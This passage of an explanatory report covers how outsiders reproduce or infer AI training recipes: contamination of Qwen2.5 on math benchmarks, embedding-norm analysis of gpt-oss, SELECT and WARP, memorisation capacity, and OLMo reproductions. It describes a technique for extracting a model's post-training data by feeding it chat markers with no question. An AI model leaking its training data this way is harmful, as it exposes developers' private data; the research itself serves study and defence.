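| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data contained many of the older problems. Skill in mathematics is unlikely to help a model guess the exact wording of a question, and the ability disappears on the two tests that came out after the models. The Qwen models also correctly answered many of the truncated problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 53.6% of those in MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

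To test whether memorisation also explained the effect of random rewards, Wu's team wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions no model had seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but with random rewards training was unstable and the model improved slightly or not at all. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. The team concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came mainly from memorised problems.

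Their second experiment is less convincing than the first. Besides being novel, arithmetic with long decimal answers uses few of the reasoning habits that help with contest problems, so random rewards might have failed there even if they had strengthened good reasoning on MATH-500. Wu's team also had to change the reward, giving partial credit for close answers because exactly correct ones were so rare.

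Some later studies disagree. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which also examines random rewards, argues that contamination did not affect its training data, because none of its datasets appear among the sources Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weak evidence, since a list of sources does not show everything in a large web collection. The paper also notes that Alibaba had acknowledged a possible overlap between the training and test sets of MATH, the source of MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* describes another objection, that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family. That paper treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

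### What contamination means for DAPO

Wu's team did not test Qwen2.5-32B, which Yu's team and DeepSeek used. The 7-billion-weight version completed four of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and a larger model trained on similar data would probably have memorised at least as many. So the scores of 30, 47 and 50, and DeepSeek's 72.6 for distillation, may all be too high.

The differences between these scores are harder to attribute to memorisation. All four scores come from the same base model on the same test, so memorisation would have to help some training methods much more than others. One method might be better at bringing out memorised answers, but nothing in DAPO's four changes seems designed to do that, and replacing questions whose answers all earned the same reward mainly gave the model more useful examples.

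The starting scores are also misleading. Yu's team reports that Qwen2.5-32B began near 0% on AIME 2024. Wu's team found that Qwen's base models do much worse when a question comes in the official chat format, which they did not learn in pretraining. Much of the early improvement on MATH-500 came from adapting to this format, which returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to about the score it got without the format before reasoning training. Part of DAPO's rise from near 0% to 30% on AIME 2024 could have a similar cause.

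DeepSeek's own results are better evidence that the method teaches reasoning. R1 solved 75% of AIME 2025, a contest held after its release. DeepSeek also used the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before there were any reasoning models whose output could have entered its training data. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's own assistant version of the model. Because this 7-billion-weight model, which had more mathematics in its training, did improve, the result also suggests that size alone did not cause the failures in DeepSeek's early trials.

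### What later work has settled

In 2025, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero released working code, data and settings for reasoning training in mathematics at 32 billion weights. K2-Horizon added the data and code for a complete model in 2026. DeepSeek's own questions and its 800,000 examples remain private, apart from the samples. Neither DAPO nor Open-Reasoner-Zero attempted R1's full four-stage training at its full size, and DAPO covered only mathematics. Their success provides little evidence about the later stages, for which DeepSeek built one network to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of responses, and another to score safety, using 106,000 labelled prompts.

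Researchers have made less progress in explaining where the gains come from. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the cause inside Qwen2.5's network and hypothesizes that faulty rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points to a broader effect. The study used a checkpoint of OLMo 2 that scored 20.5% on a set of mathematics problems. In training, it replaced the questions with strings of random tokens, kept only an instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning, and decided each reward by coin toss. After 500 steps, the score had risen to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

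Random rewards teach no mathematics, so the checkpoint must already have been able to solve many more problems than its first score suggested. The result contradicts the idea that random rewards help only Qwen. It may depend on the choice of checkpoint, though, since earlier experiments with OLMo 2 and Llama found little benefit. For a company copying R1's method, a large benchmark gain is therefore poor evidence that the reward or the set of questions is good. Training the same model with random rewards would show how much of the gain to discount.

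### What R1's weights added to the paper

Hu's and Yu's teams trained Alibaba's weights rather than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had not released the 32-billion-weight model from its reinforcement-learning run, so they could not examine the model they were trying to match. They could not have learned the clipping setting, the length limit or how often to replace the reference copy from R1's weights, so they had to find workable values by experiment. DeepSeek eventually published its own values in a paper.

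R1's weights did help with distillation. DeepSeek withheld its 800,000 examples, but anyone who can run R1 can have it answer new questions, keep the correct answers and train another model on them. A paid service that displayed R1's reasoning would have allowed this too. As with V3, outsiders could also use the weights to confirm the reported scores, at a time when nobody outside OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning could produce a model as good as o1.

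The reproductions depended much more on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning works only if the base model is strong enough, and few university groups could have pretrained such a model. With Alibaba's weights, they could start with post-training. But Alibaba had not released the training data, so researchers could not search it for the test problems. Wu's team had to look for traces of those problems in the model's output instead.

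## gpt-oss: inferring training data and methods from the weights

The groups that reproduced R1's reasoning training worked mainly from DeepSeek's paper. OpenAI published much less about gpt-oss, the pair of reasoning models it released in August 2025, so outsiders had to study the weights to learn how it trained them. Other researchers have tried to recover training data from smaller models, where they could check their answers.

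### What OpenAI disclosed

The model card for gpt-oss describes the architecture in detail but covers the pretraining data in a few sentences. OpenAI describes the data as "trillions of tokens, with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". It says it reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, and that the models' knowledge ends in June 2024. The card doesn't give the data sources or their proportions, the optimizer, the learning rate or the batch size. For post-training, OpenAI used reinforcement-learning techniques similar to those used for o3, one of its closed reasoning models.

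According to the card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. OpenAI doesn't give the speed at which they ran, so a rival can make only a loose estimate of the number of training tokens, which is of little use. The model has 5.1 billion active weights, and training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token. The run could therefore have covered about 25 trillion tokens if each processor managed 100 trillion operations per second, or about 98 trillion tokens if each managed 400 trillion.

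### Tokens that gpt-oss never saw

In September 2025, an outside researcher looked for traces of the training data in gpt-oss's embedding table. This table has a row of 2,880 numbers, called an embedding, for each of the 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary. When a token appears in a text, the model looks up its row and starts its calculation from those numbers. The researcher measured the length, or norm, of every row:

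‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e₂₈₈₀²)

The longest rows had lengths above 240, but about 936 rows formed a separate group with lengths of around 2. This group contained tokens that OpenAI had reserved for later use, 13 single-byte tokens (11 of them for values that never occur in valid UTF-8, the usual encoding for text), and one garbled character sequence. These tokens probably never appeared in the model's training data.

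The researcher's explanation for the short rows was weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights slightly at every update. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of under-trained tokens, explains why this can mark unused tokens. If a model has separate tables for reading and for predicting tokens, a token that never appears in the text receives no other change to its input row. With a learning rate η_t at step t and a decay setting λ, its length after T updates is

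‖e_T‖ = ‖e_0‖ · (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ)

For example, if η is 4 × 10⁻⁴ and λ is 0.1, each update removes 0.004% of the length, but 100,000 updates leave less than 2% of it. The model card's weight counts confirm that gpt-oss has separate input and output tables. OpenAI gives a combined count of 1.16 billion weights, which matches two tables of 201,088 by 2,880 numbers.

*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model whose training data and settings are public. The model had 251 rows with lengths close to zero. None of the corresponding tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training corpus, and 250 of the rows had lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths. For a row to shrink that far from a length of about 1, the products η_tλ must add up to about 26.3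 over the whole run. OLMoE's published schedule gives a total of 26 to 27.

This does reflect the training settings, but it is only one number, and a run with twice the decay and half as many updates would leave rows of the same length. The researcher who studied gpt-oss suggested using the average length of the 936 rows to estimate how many updates OpenAI had made, and their spread to estimate the spread of the random starting weights. The first estimate needs the learning rates, the decay setting and the starting length, none of which OpenAI has published.

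It also depends on OpenAI having applied weight decay to the embeddings. In a discussion thread reproduced by the site frontpage, one commenter objected that developers usually exempt embeddings from it, and another suggested that the 936 rows had stayed near their starting values. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports turning weight decay off for embeddings because shrinking them made the gradients grow. But many developers evidently leave it on, since Liu and colleagues found usable tokens with lengths below a millionth in 67 of 190 open models with separate tables.

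For gpt-oss, the second commenter's explanation fits at least as well. A row of 2,880 random numbers has a length of 2 if the numbers have a typical size of 0.037, which is about twice the 0.02 that many developers use for starting weights. OLMoE's unused rows had shrunk to a length of almost zero. Both explanations imply that gpt-oss was never trained on the 936 tokens. But if the rows never changed during training, their length is evidence of how OpenAI initialised the table, not of how long it trained the model.

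### Long embeddings and the order of training

The English tokens with the longest rows included "accordingly", "code", "Moreover", "settings" and "logic". The researcher noted that many of them are common in reasoning about code and offered two explanations. OpenAI might have finished training with reinforcement learning on programming, while weight decay shrank the rows of other tokens, or training might make unusually large changes to the rows of tokens used in reasoning.

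The first explanation is doubtful even if OpenAI did apply decay to the embeddings. DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning run on Qwen2.5-32B used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for a little over 10,000 updates. With λ at 0.1, decay over such a run would shorten an unused row by about 0.2%, far too little to make the other rows stand out. OpenAI may have used different settings, but even if it did, a row's length also depends on how often its token appears, in what contexts, and how the network scales its inputs. The list fits the model card's account of training on code and reasoning, but it does not establish which stage came last.

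The longest rows outside English included words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, and Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. OpenAI builds its vocabulary from a sample of text, and spam in the sample can give a phrase its own token even if the phrase is rare in the data that trains the model. The model handles these "glitch tokens" badly. When the researcher asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a word in Malayalam that apparently means "people".

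GPT-5's weights are secret, but the model uses essentially the same vocabulary as gpt-oss, so the researcher could use gpt-oss's embeddings to choose strings to test on GPT-5. OpenAI had already published the vocabulary, and people had noticed the Chinese phrases in it when GPT-4o came out, so the gpt-oss weights mainly narrowed the search.

### What the recognition test established

The researcher took the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and two gpt-oss models to translate each one into English and name its language. Each model had four attempts per token. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time. All five models were right every time on two tokens, and no model was ever right on about a quarter of them. Claude 4, which uses a different vocabulary, answered correctly throughout, so the phrases were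 not especially hard to translate.

A correct translation of a phrase that has its own token is good evidence that the token occurred in training. The model receives only the row for that token (say, token 162657), not the phrase's characters, so it cannot work out the meaning from the spelling. This is a rare case of reliable membership inference, the task of deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data.

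A failed translation is weaker evidence that the token was absent from the training data. The unrecognised phrases also had long embeddings, unlike the 936 apparently unused tokens, so training had probably changed them. The phrases may have appeared too rarely in training for the models to learn what they meant.

The source of the text is harder to establish. The researcher noticed that recognised phrases tended to have more search results on GitHub, a code-hosting site that contains spam pages and lists of blocked phrases. The rank correlation between the number of results and the number of correct answers was 0.448, where 1 would mean a perfect match between the rankings. But as the researcher acknowledged, a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too. Commenters on frontpage added that advertisements for Chinese adult sites also turn up in pirated books and film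 subtitles. The test therefore doesn't show that OpenAI collected text from adult websites, or even from GitHub.

A rival would need to know which data made gpt-oss good, and in what proportions. Knowing that the training data included a few spam phrases would help little.

### SELECT: finding substitute training data

A more useful approach is to look for text that would have had the same effect on the weights as the hidden data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin et al., 2025) does this for fine-tuning with a method called SELECT, which requires the weights of both the base model, θ_0, and the fine-tuned model, θ_f. The difference θ_f − θ_0 is the sum of all the changes fine-tuning made.

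Training the base model on a text x would move its weights in the direction −∇ℓ(x; θ_0), where ℓ is the loss on that text. SELECT searches a large pool of public text for a set B whose combined push points from the base model towards the fine-tuned one:

maximise Σ −∇ℓ(x; θ_0) · (θ_f − θ_0), summed over the texts x in B

The dot product is large when a text's push agrees with the change that actually took place. (Morris and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which gradient descent requires.)

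Taking the texts with the highest individual scores works badly because they tend to resemble one another. SELECT builds the set greedily, adding whichever text most improves the total so far. As printed, the score is a plain sum, which would favour near-duplicates just as much. The method therefore presumably compares the direction of the total and not its size. Suppose the target direction is (1, 1) and three texts push by (3, 1), (3, 0.9) and (0, 3). The first two have the highest individual scores, but together they push mostly along the first axis. A greedy search for the best direction takes the first text and then the third, because their total, (3, 4), points much closer to the target direction.

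The pool has no labels, so the fine-tuned model supplies them. A text's gradient changes during training, so SELECT also averages over artificial checkpoints, made by mixing the two sets of weights in different proportions. To reduce computation, it calculates gradients only for the model's last layer and compresses each one to 4,096 numbers.

For the main test, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, on 10,000 examples of a classification task. They then chose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which came from the true training set, and trained a new classifier on those 1,000. The table gives the accuracy of the new classifiers in percent.

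| Task | Categories | Random passages | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 65.6 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| DBPedia (types of article) | 14 | 40.2 | 59.9 | 88.0 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 80.9 |

On AG News, SELECT closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between random passages and the true data. It closed about two-fifths on DBPedia and a third on IMDB, where guessing would score 50%. In a separate experiment, a pool of DBPedia's own articles gave only 60.3%. The true texts helped little when the method had to pick 1,000 of them and label them itself, so the choice of pool did not cause most of the shortfall on DBPedia.

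Morris and colleagues also fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models on ordinary text and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens. With the 3-billion-weight model, random text gave 3.31, SELECT 2.30 and the true data 2.01. With the 1-billion-weight model, SELECT gave 2.61 and picking the text the model found easiest to predict gave 2.63, so most of the benefit there did not require comparing gradients.

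The selected text also resembled the hidden data hardly more than random text did. In the Llama experiments, its measured distance from the hidden data was 1.329, compared with 1.331 for random text. SELECT finds a workable substitute for the training data, which may be all a rival wants, but it does not reveal what the developer used.

Morris and colleagues assume that the attacker has the base model and knows the optimizer and the number of training steps. OpenAI released only the finished gpt-oss models, so outsiders can't calculate the difference between the base and finished weights, which SELECT needs. DeepSeek published both V3's base model and R1, which makes them a possible target. But R1 has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest model Morris and colleagues tested, and much of its post-training was reinforcement learning on answers the model wrote itself rather than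 training on a fixed set of texts.

### WARP: estimating data proportions

A rival might learn how much of each kind of text the developer used, even without finding the texts. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) try to recover these proportions for fine-tuning data. Their method needs the base model as well as the fine-tuned one, and a small sample of labelled text from every category, drawn from the same source as the hidden data.

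WARP creates 15 artificial checkpoints between the base weights and the fine-tuned weights:

θ̃_t = (1 − α_t) θ_base + α_t θ_ft

The number α_t rises from near 0 to near 1. At each checkpoint, the method takes every sample text and measures how far its gradient would push the model towards the finished weights:

m = −∇ℓ(x; θ̃_t) · v / ‖v‖, where v = θ_ft − θ̃_t

It then averages the scores for each category. Texts from a category that made up a large share of the fine-tuning data should score higher on average. A simple version converts the averages directly into proportions. A more accurate version converts them with a small neural network, trained using models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves on known mixtures.

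Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and the smallest GPT-2, both with a little over 100 million weights. They fine-tuned each model on 40 mixtures from each of four datasets, using 5,000 examples per mixture. The table shows the average error in a category's share.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Count texts that seem to have been in training | 0.063 | 0.141 |
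| WARP, simple version | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained version | 0.046 | 0.104 |

An error of 0.104 is large. If the true shares were 40, 30, 20 and 10%, an estimate of 60, 20, 15 and 5% would have an error of 0.10, as would an estimate of four equal shares. WARP beat equal shares on average because many of the test mixtures were more lopsided than this. On the dataset with the most categories, ten, its best error with GPT-2 was 0.063, compared with 0.069 for equal shares and 0.059 for counting texts. Counting texts also did better than the simple version of WARP on BERT, although Huang and colleagues write that the simple version beats every baseline.

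The artificial checkpoints worked better than real ones saved during fine-tuning. With BERT and the trained version, real checkpoints gave an error of 0.074. Huang and colleagues think the straight path between the two models avoids the random variation of real training. Withholding intermediate checkpoints therefore gives a developer little protection from WARP.

The "domains" in these tests were classes within a single dataset, such as sports and business news, and the researchers knew the full list. A rival studying a frontier model would have to guess the categories and obtain similar text. To use the trained version of WARP, the rival would also have to fine-tune the base model dozens of times. Huang and colleagues leave open whether WARP works on large models trained in several stages on dozens of kinds of data.

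### Reading attributes directly from weights

If many related models are available, a program can learn to recognise how particular training data changes a model's weights. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this on image models fine-tuned from a shared base on different sets of image classes. A second network, trained on models whose data is known, predicts which classes a new model was fine-tuned on. Subtracting the base model's weights first makes the differences easier to detect. A version that learns what to subtract reached 97.3% accuracy on one family of models, compared with 91.1% for the previous best method, and 79.1% compared with 77.9% on the hardest of the four families.

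The refined version doesn't need the base model, because it can start from the average of the related models. But it needs many such models with known training data. Nobody outside OpenAI has a collection of models that share gpt-oss's pretraining and differ only in known ways.

General-purpose language models can also try to interpret weights without special training. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, responded to a report that GPT-6 Astra could tell what small networks had learned by reading their weights. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 for each, as plain text and without any tools. Claude correctly named CIFAR-10, a famous set of small photographs in ten classes, with about 90% confidence.

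Claude also named CIFAR-10 as the training data for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food, a dataset with the same image size and number of classes as CIFAR-10. Given a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, it described photographs of animals. Ahmed then rearranged the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, leaving its accuracy unchanged. Claude still correctly found that four outputs formed a group; these were the vehicle classes. But it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong.

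A correct guess about a dataset may therefore come from knowing which datasets are popular. The same problem could affect guesses about a frontier model, since anyone would expect its training data to include web pages, GitHub and Wikipedia. To test such guesses convincingly, researchers need a case where the familiar answer is wrong, as in Ahmed's experiment.

Claude recovered one training setting, the approximate number of updates, by arithmetic. Some layers keep a running average of how much their inputs vary, which starts at 1 and by default retains 90% of its old value at each update. If the inputs vary very little, the average after three updates is about 0.9³, or 0.729. Claude saw values near this and correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three updates. The method works only near the start of training, because the starting value soon has little effect on the average.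 Ahmed ran most of the tests only once and did not test Claude with software that could run the networks.

### How much of the data could fit in the weights?

The methods above recover only a little information. To see whether better methods could recover a whole training corpus, we can compare the size of the corpus with the amount of information the weights can hold.

A different team with the same lead author, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity. They trained small models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. If H(x) is the number of bits needed to write down the data, and H(x | θ) is the number needed by someone who has the model, then

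memorised bits = H(x) − H(x | θ)

Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 704 bits. As the team added strings, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 2.4 trillion bits, or about 302 gigabytes. If a token averages four one-byte characters, the training text was about 59 terabytes, nearly 200 times as much. Even if software could compress that text to a tenth of its size, only about 5% of it would fit in the weights.

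Other estimates of capacity differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, where the lower figure comes from experiments on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per weight with random data and a different family of small models.

| Bits per weight | Capacity of DeepSeek-V3 | Bits available per training token |
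|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 67 GB | 0.04 |
| 2 | 168 GB | 0.09 |
| 3.6 | 302 GB | 0.16 |
| 4 | 336 GB | 0.18 |

These figures are rough. The largest model that Morris's team used to measure capacity had 20 million weights, and DeepSeek-V3 has more than 30,000 times as many. The team also trained its models on the same strings many times, while a large model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times. None of the team's models was a mixture of experts, and nobody knows whether a mixture of experts stores as much per weight.

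The number of bits used to store each weight may matter too. Morris's team found that doubling it from 16 to 32 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. But OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss's weights in just 4.25 bits each. At 3.6 bits of memorised data per weight, gpt-oss-120b would hold 53 gigabytes of it in a 65-gigabyte file, leaving little room for anything else. The 3.6-bit figure therefore probably does not apply to models compressed this heavily.

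A model trained on real text also uses much of its capacity for general patterns, such as grammar and arithmetic, that do not identify any one document. Morris's team found that models memorised individual texts until their capacity was full, then increasingly learned patterns that many texts share. The capacity is therefore an upper limit on how much anyone could recover, and the real amount is likely much lower.

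Individual texts can also differ greatly from the average. A passage repeated thousands of times may survive word for word, and researchers can sometimes extract such passages by prompting the model. It is difficult even to detect whether an ordinary document was in the training data. When Morris's team trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on about seven tokens per weight, a standard detection test based on the loss did little better than guessing. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per weight, about three times as many.

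### A recipe is much smaller than a corpus

These limits do not rule out recovering the training recipe, which is short. Touvron and colleagues described Llama 1's data mixture with seven percentages, and a learning-rate schedule can be written in a few lines. A complete set of proportions, settings and filtering rules might fill a megabyte, about 1/300,000 of DeepSeek-V3's estimated capacity.

The training recipe is hard to infer from the weights because they contain only its effects, and different recipes can have effects that nobody knows how to tell apart. A rival could test a guess by training a model that way and comparing the results, but at full scale each test would cost as much as the original run.

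The table lists what researchers have recovered from finished weights and the largest language model in each case.

| Part of the recipe | Largest model | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a rare string occurred | gpt-oss-120b | Reliable when the string has its own token and the model recognises it |
| Combined effect of learning rate and weight decay | OLMoE, 7 billion weights | Matched a schedule that was already public |
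| Substitute fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Useful, but not the original text |
| Proportions of fine-tuning data | GPT-2, about 124 million weights | Average error of 0.104 when the categories were known |

None of these methods has recovered the pretraining mixture of a large model. SELECT and WARP compare a fine-tuned model with the base it started from. For pretraining, the starting point is the random initial weights, which developers rarely publish. Even if they did, the difference between the initial and final weights would combine hundreds of thousands of updates, and a gradient computed at the initial weights would indicate very little about most of them.

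Researchers have also found no way to read the batch size, the order of the training stages, the filtering rules or the reward programs from a large model's weights. Some of these may leave traces that nobody has learned to detect. A filter affects the weights only by determining which text the model trains on, and many different filters would select nearly the same text. Abandoned experiments on other models leave no trace in the released weights.

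## OLMo: comparing released data with data extracted from a model

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the data, code and checkpoints for its OLMo models, so outsiders can check their guesses about what the models were trained on. They mostly can't do this for gpt-oss, because OpenAI has never published its training data. In October 2025, researchers mostly at Google DeepMind used OLMo to test how much post-training data they could extract from a finished model. They then trained one model on the original data and another on the extracted data, and compared the scores.

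### What Ai2 releases

The first release, described in *OLMo* (2024), included the whole pretraining corpus, more than 500 checkpoints, and tools that show which text the model was trained on at each step. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues published the exact text for every stage, including 100 billion tokens for mid-training and up to 100 billion for long documents. They also released the larger pools they chose it from, and small samples for people with little computing power. The post-training data includes example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and questions for reinforcement learning. One set of questions has no overlap with the pretraining data, so researchers can repeat R1-Zero's experiment without the doubts about memorisation that apply to Qwen2.5.

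Ai2 updated the 32-billion-weight model in December 2025, after another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 processors. Its newer language models are smaller. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five, with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, released in November 2026 with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The largest took about a week to train on 128 processors. It averages 56.5 on Ai2's test suite, compared with 56.7 for SmolLM3 3B, which used more than twice as many tokens. Ai2 is also preparing for larger models. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presents new open software for training mixtures of experts with up to trillions of weights, and Ai2 is using this software for the next generation of Olmo.

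### Who has reproduced or reused the recipe

Google has repeated most of the training of Olmo 3's 7-billion-weight base model to test its training software on TPUs, its own processors. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) describe the work in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*. They started from Ai2's public random initial weights and trained on about 5.93 trillion tokens over 1.41 million updates. The loss followed Ai2's published curve to the end, and the model matched Ai2's on text kept out of training. They also reproduced the mid-training stage, but have not yet run the long-document stage or post-training.

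A bug in the program that feeds text to Google's model caused it to memorise text, so at one point it appeared to be beating Ai2's model. The engineers discovered this by testing the model on text it had not seen. Even with the complete recipe, they had to recognise that the result was suspiciously good.

Google also used the reproduction as a baseline to test replacing the model's 32 attention heads with 16 heads of twice the size. The modified model ran 12.4% faster on TPUs, and its loss matched the original design's over 120 billion tokens. Ai2 staff co-wrote the post, so the project does not show how well an outside team working alone would have done.

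Other groups reuse parts of the recipe. Marin, a project that began at Stanford and is now part of the non-profit Open Athena, trains models in public. In a retrospective on its 8-billion-weight model, Marin credits work such as OLMo 2 for its decision to add better data late in pretraining. Marin also depends on other developers' data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) lists 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens, most of them from Ai2, Nvidia, Hugging Face and a European Union language project.

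Researchers have also used Ai2's data to find out where a model's behaviour comes from. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that dialogue-heavy writing about people had an unusually large influence on the model's social reasoning. Ai2 also describes how the company Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual post-training examples and tested ways to remove it. A rival could use such findings to choose its own data.

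### Getting a model to write its own training questions

A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed format, with special markers that show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Developers usually introduce these markers in post-training, so the model has seen them only around post-training examples.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, made use of this. Normally the user's question follows the marker that opens the user's turn. Barbero's team supplied the marker and left out the question, so the model wrote a question itself and then answered it. If m stands for the opening markers, the model draws each token from

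p(x_t | m, x_1, …, x_{t−1})

During training, the text after m came from the post-training data, so the model has learned to predict similar text there. Each attempt produces a different question because the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

The method needs control over the exact tokens that enter the model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights has that control, but a paid service normally adds the markers itself and runs the model only after the customer enters a question. Unlike SELECT and WARP, the method does not need the base model or gradients.

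Other researchers had already used the same technique to create training data, and suspected that some of the output was the model's own training data. To check, Barbero's team used OLMo 2, because its post-training data is public. Its supervised fine-tuning set has 939,000 examples.

### Why string matching misses most of the copies

To find the nearest training example to each generated text, Barbero's team used an embedding model. This is a network that turns a whole text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If e(g) is the vector of a generated text and e(x_i) the vector of training example i, the score is

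s(g) = max_i e(g) · e(x_i)

Every vector has a length of 1, so identical texts score 1. The team read samples at several levels of similarity and decided to count a text as memorised if it scored at least 0.95.

Earlier studies mostly compared characters. The Levenshtein distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn text A into text B, and it gives the similarity

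1 − distance(A, B) / max(length of A, length of B)

A common rule requires a similarity of 0.9 for a match. The questions "What is 12 × 3?" and "What is 47 × 8?" each have 15 characters and differ in three, so their similarity is 0.8 and they don't count as a match.

One of OLMo 2's outputs shows the difference. It is a multiple-choice question about the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, with five options. A training example has the same question and the same correct answer, 5184, but its four wrong answers are different. The similarity between the two texts is 0.699 when measured by characters and 0.986 when measured by embeddings. Both contain the same garbled explanation, in which exponents are written as ordinary digits, so 6⁴ appears as 64. A model that had merely learned this type of problem would be unlikely to repeat that mistake.

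String matching classed hardly any of 100,000 generated texts as copies. Barbero and colleagues estimate that it misses at least nine-tenths of what embeddings find. The chat markers help draw out the data. Texts that began with the full chat opening had an average embedding similarity of 0.892, compared with 0.857 for those that began with only the new-document marker.

Some of the difference between the two methods comes from a broader definition of memorisation. Embeddings can give a high score to a new problem of a familiar type, and without a telltale error it is hard to say whether the model copied it. This matters in a copyright or privacy dispute, but less to a rival, who can train on a good problem whether or not the developer used it.

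After a million attempts, some training examples had very close matches in the extracted data and others did not. The model was more likely to reproduce an example if similar text had appeared earlier in training, or if the post-training data contained several versions of it. A rival may therefore recover common types of question but miss rare ones.

### Training on the released data and on the extracted data

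Barbero's team then fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 base model twice. One run used Ai2's released examples, and the other used about 930,000 extracted examples, after filtering and processing by Google's Gemini 2.5. The table compares both models' scores, in percent, with those of Ai2's own fine-tuned model.

| Test | Ai2's model | Trained on released data | Trained on extracted data |
|---|---|---|---|
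| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.3 | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| PopQA (facts) | 23.6 | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 48.6 | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 49.5 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| DROP (reading) | 59.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.1 | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 20.7 | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 65.6 | 66.2 | 50.3 |

With the released data, the team came within a point of Ai2's scores on six of the eight tests and did slightly better on the other two. Ai2's files were enough for another group to repeat this stage.

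Training on the extracted data matched or beat training on the released data on most of the eight tests, and the average score was 49.7, compared with 50.9 for the released data. The close results on MMLU and PopQA are weak evidence of the extracted data's quality, because a model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining and both runs started from the same base. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, depends much more on post-training, and the extracted data scored 16 points lower on it. Barbero's team suspects that the model produced too few examples of this kind and that adding some from another source would help.

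The drop on MATH may have a different cause. The extracted set has about 850 million tokens and the original about 1.3 billion, so the average example is a third shorter. The extracted set may have had fewer of the long solutions that contest problems often need, though the team did not test this.

Without scores for the base model, we can't tell how much either dataset taught it. A third run on ordinary synthetic examples would have shown whether extraction has any advantage over asking a good model to invent questions. Gemini 2.5, which is far stronger than OLMo 2, may have helped the extracted data beat the original on GSM8K by removing bad examples.

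### Extracting reinforcement-learning problems

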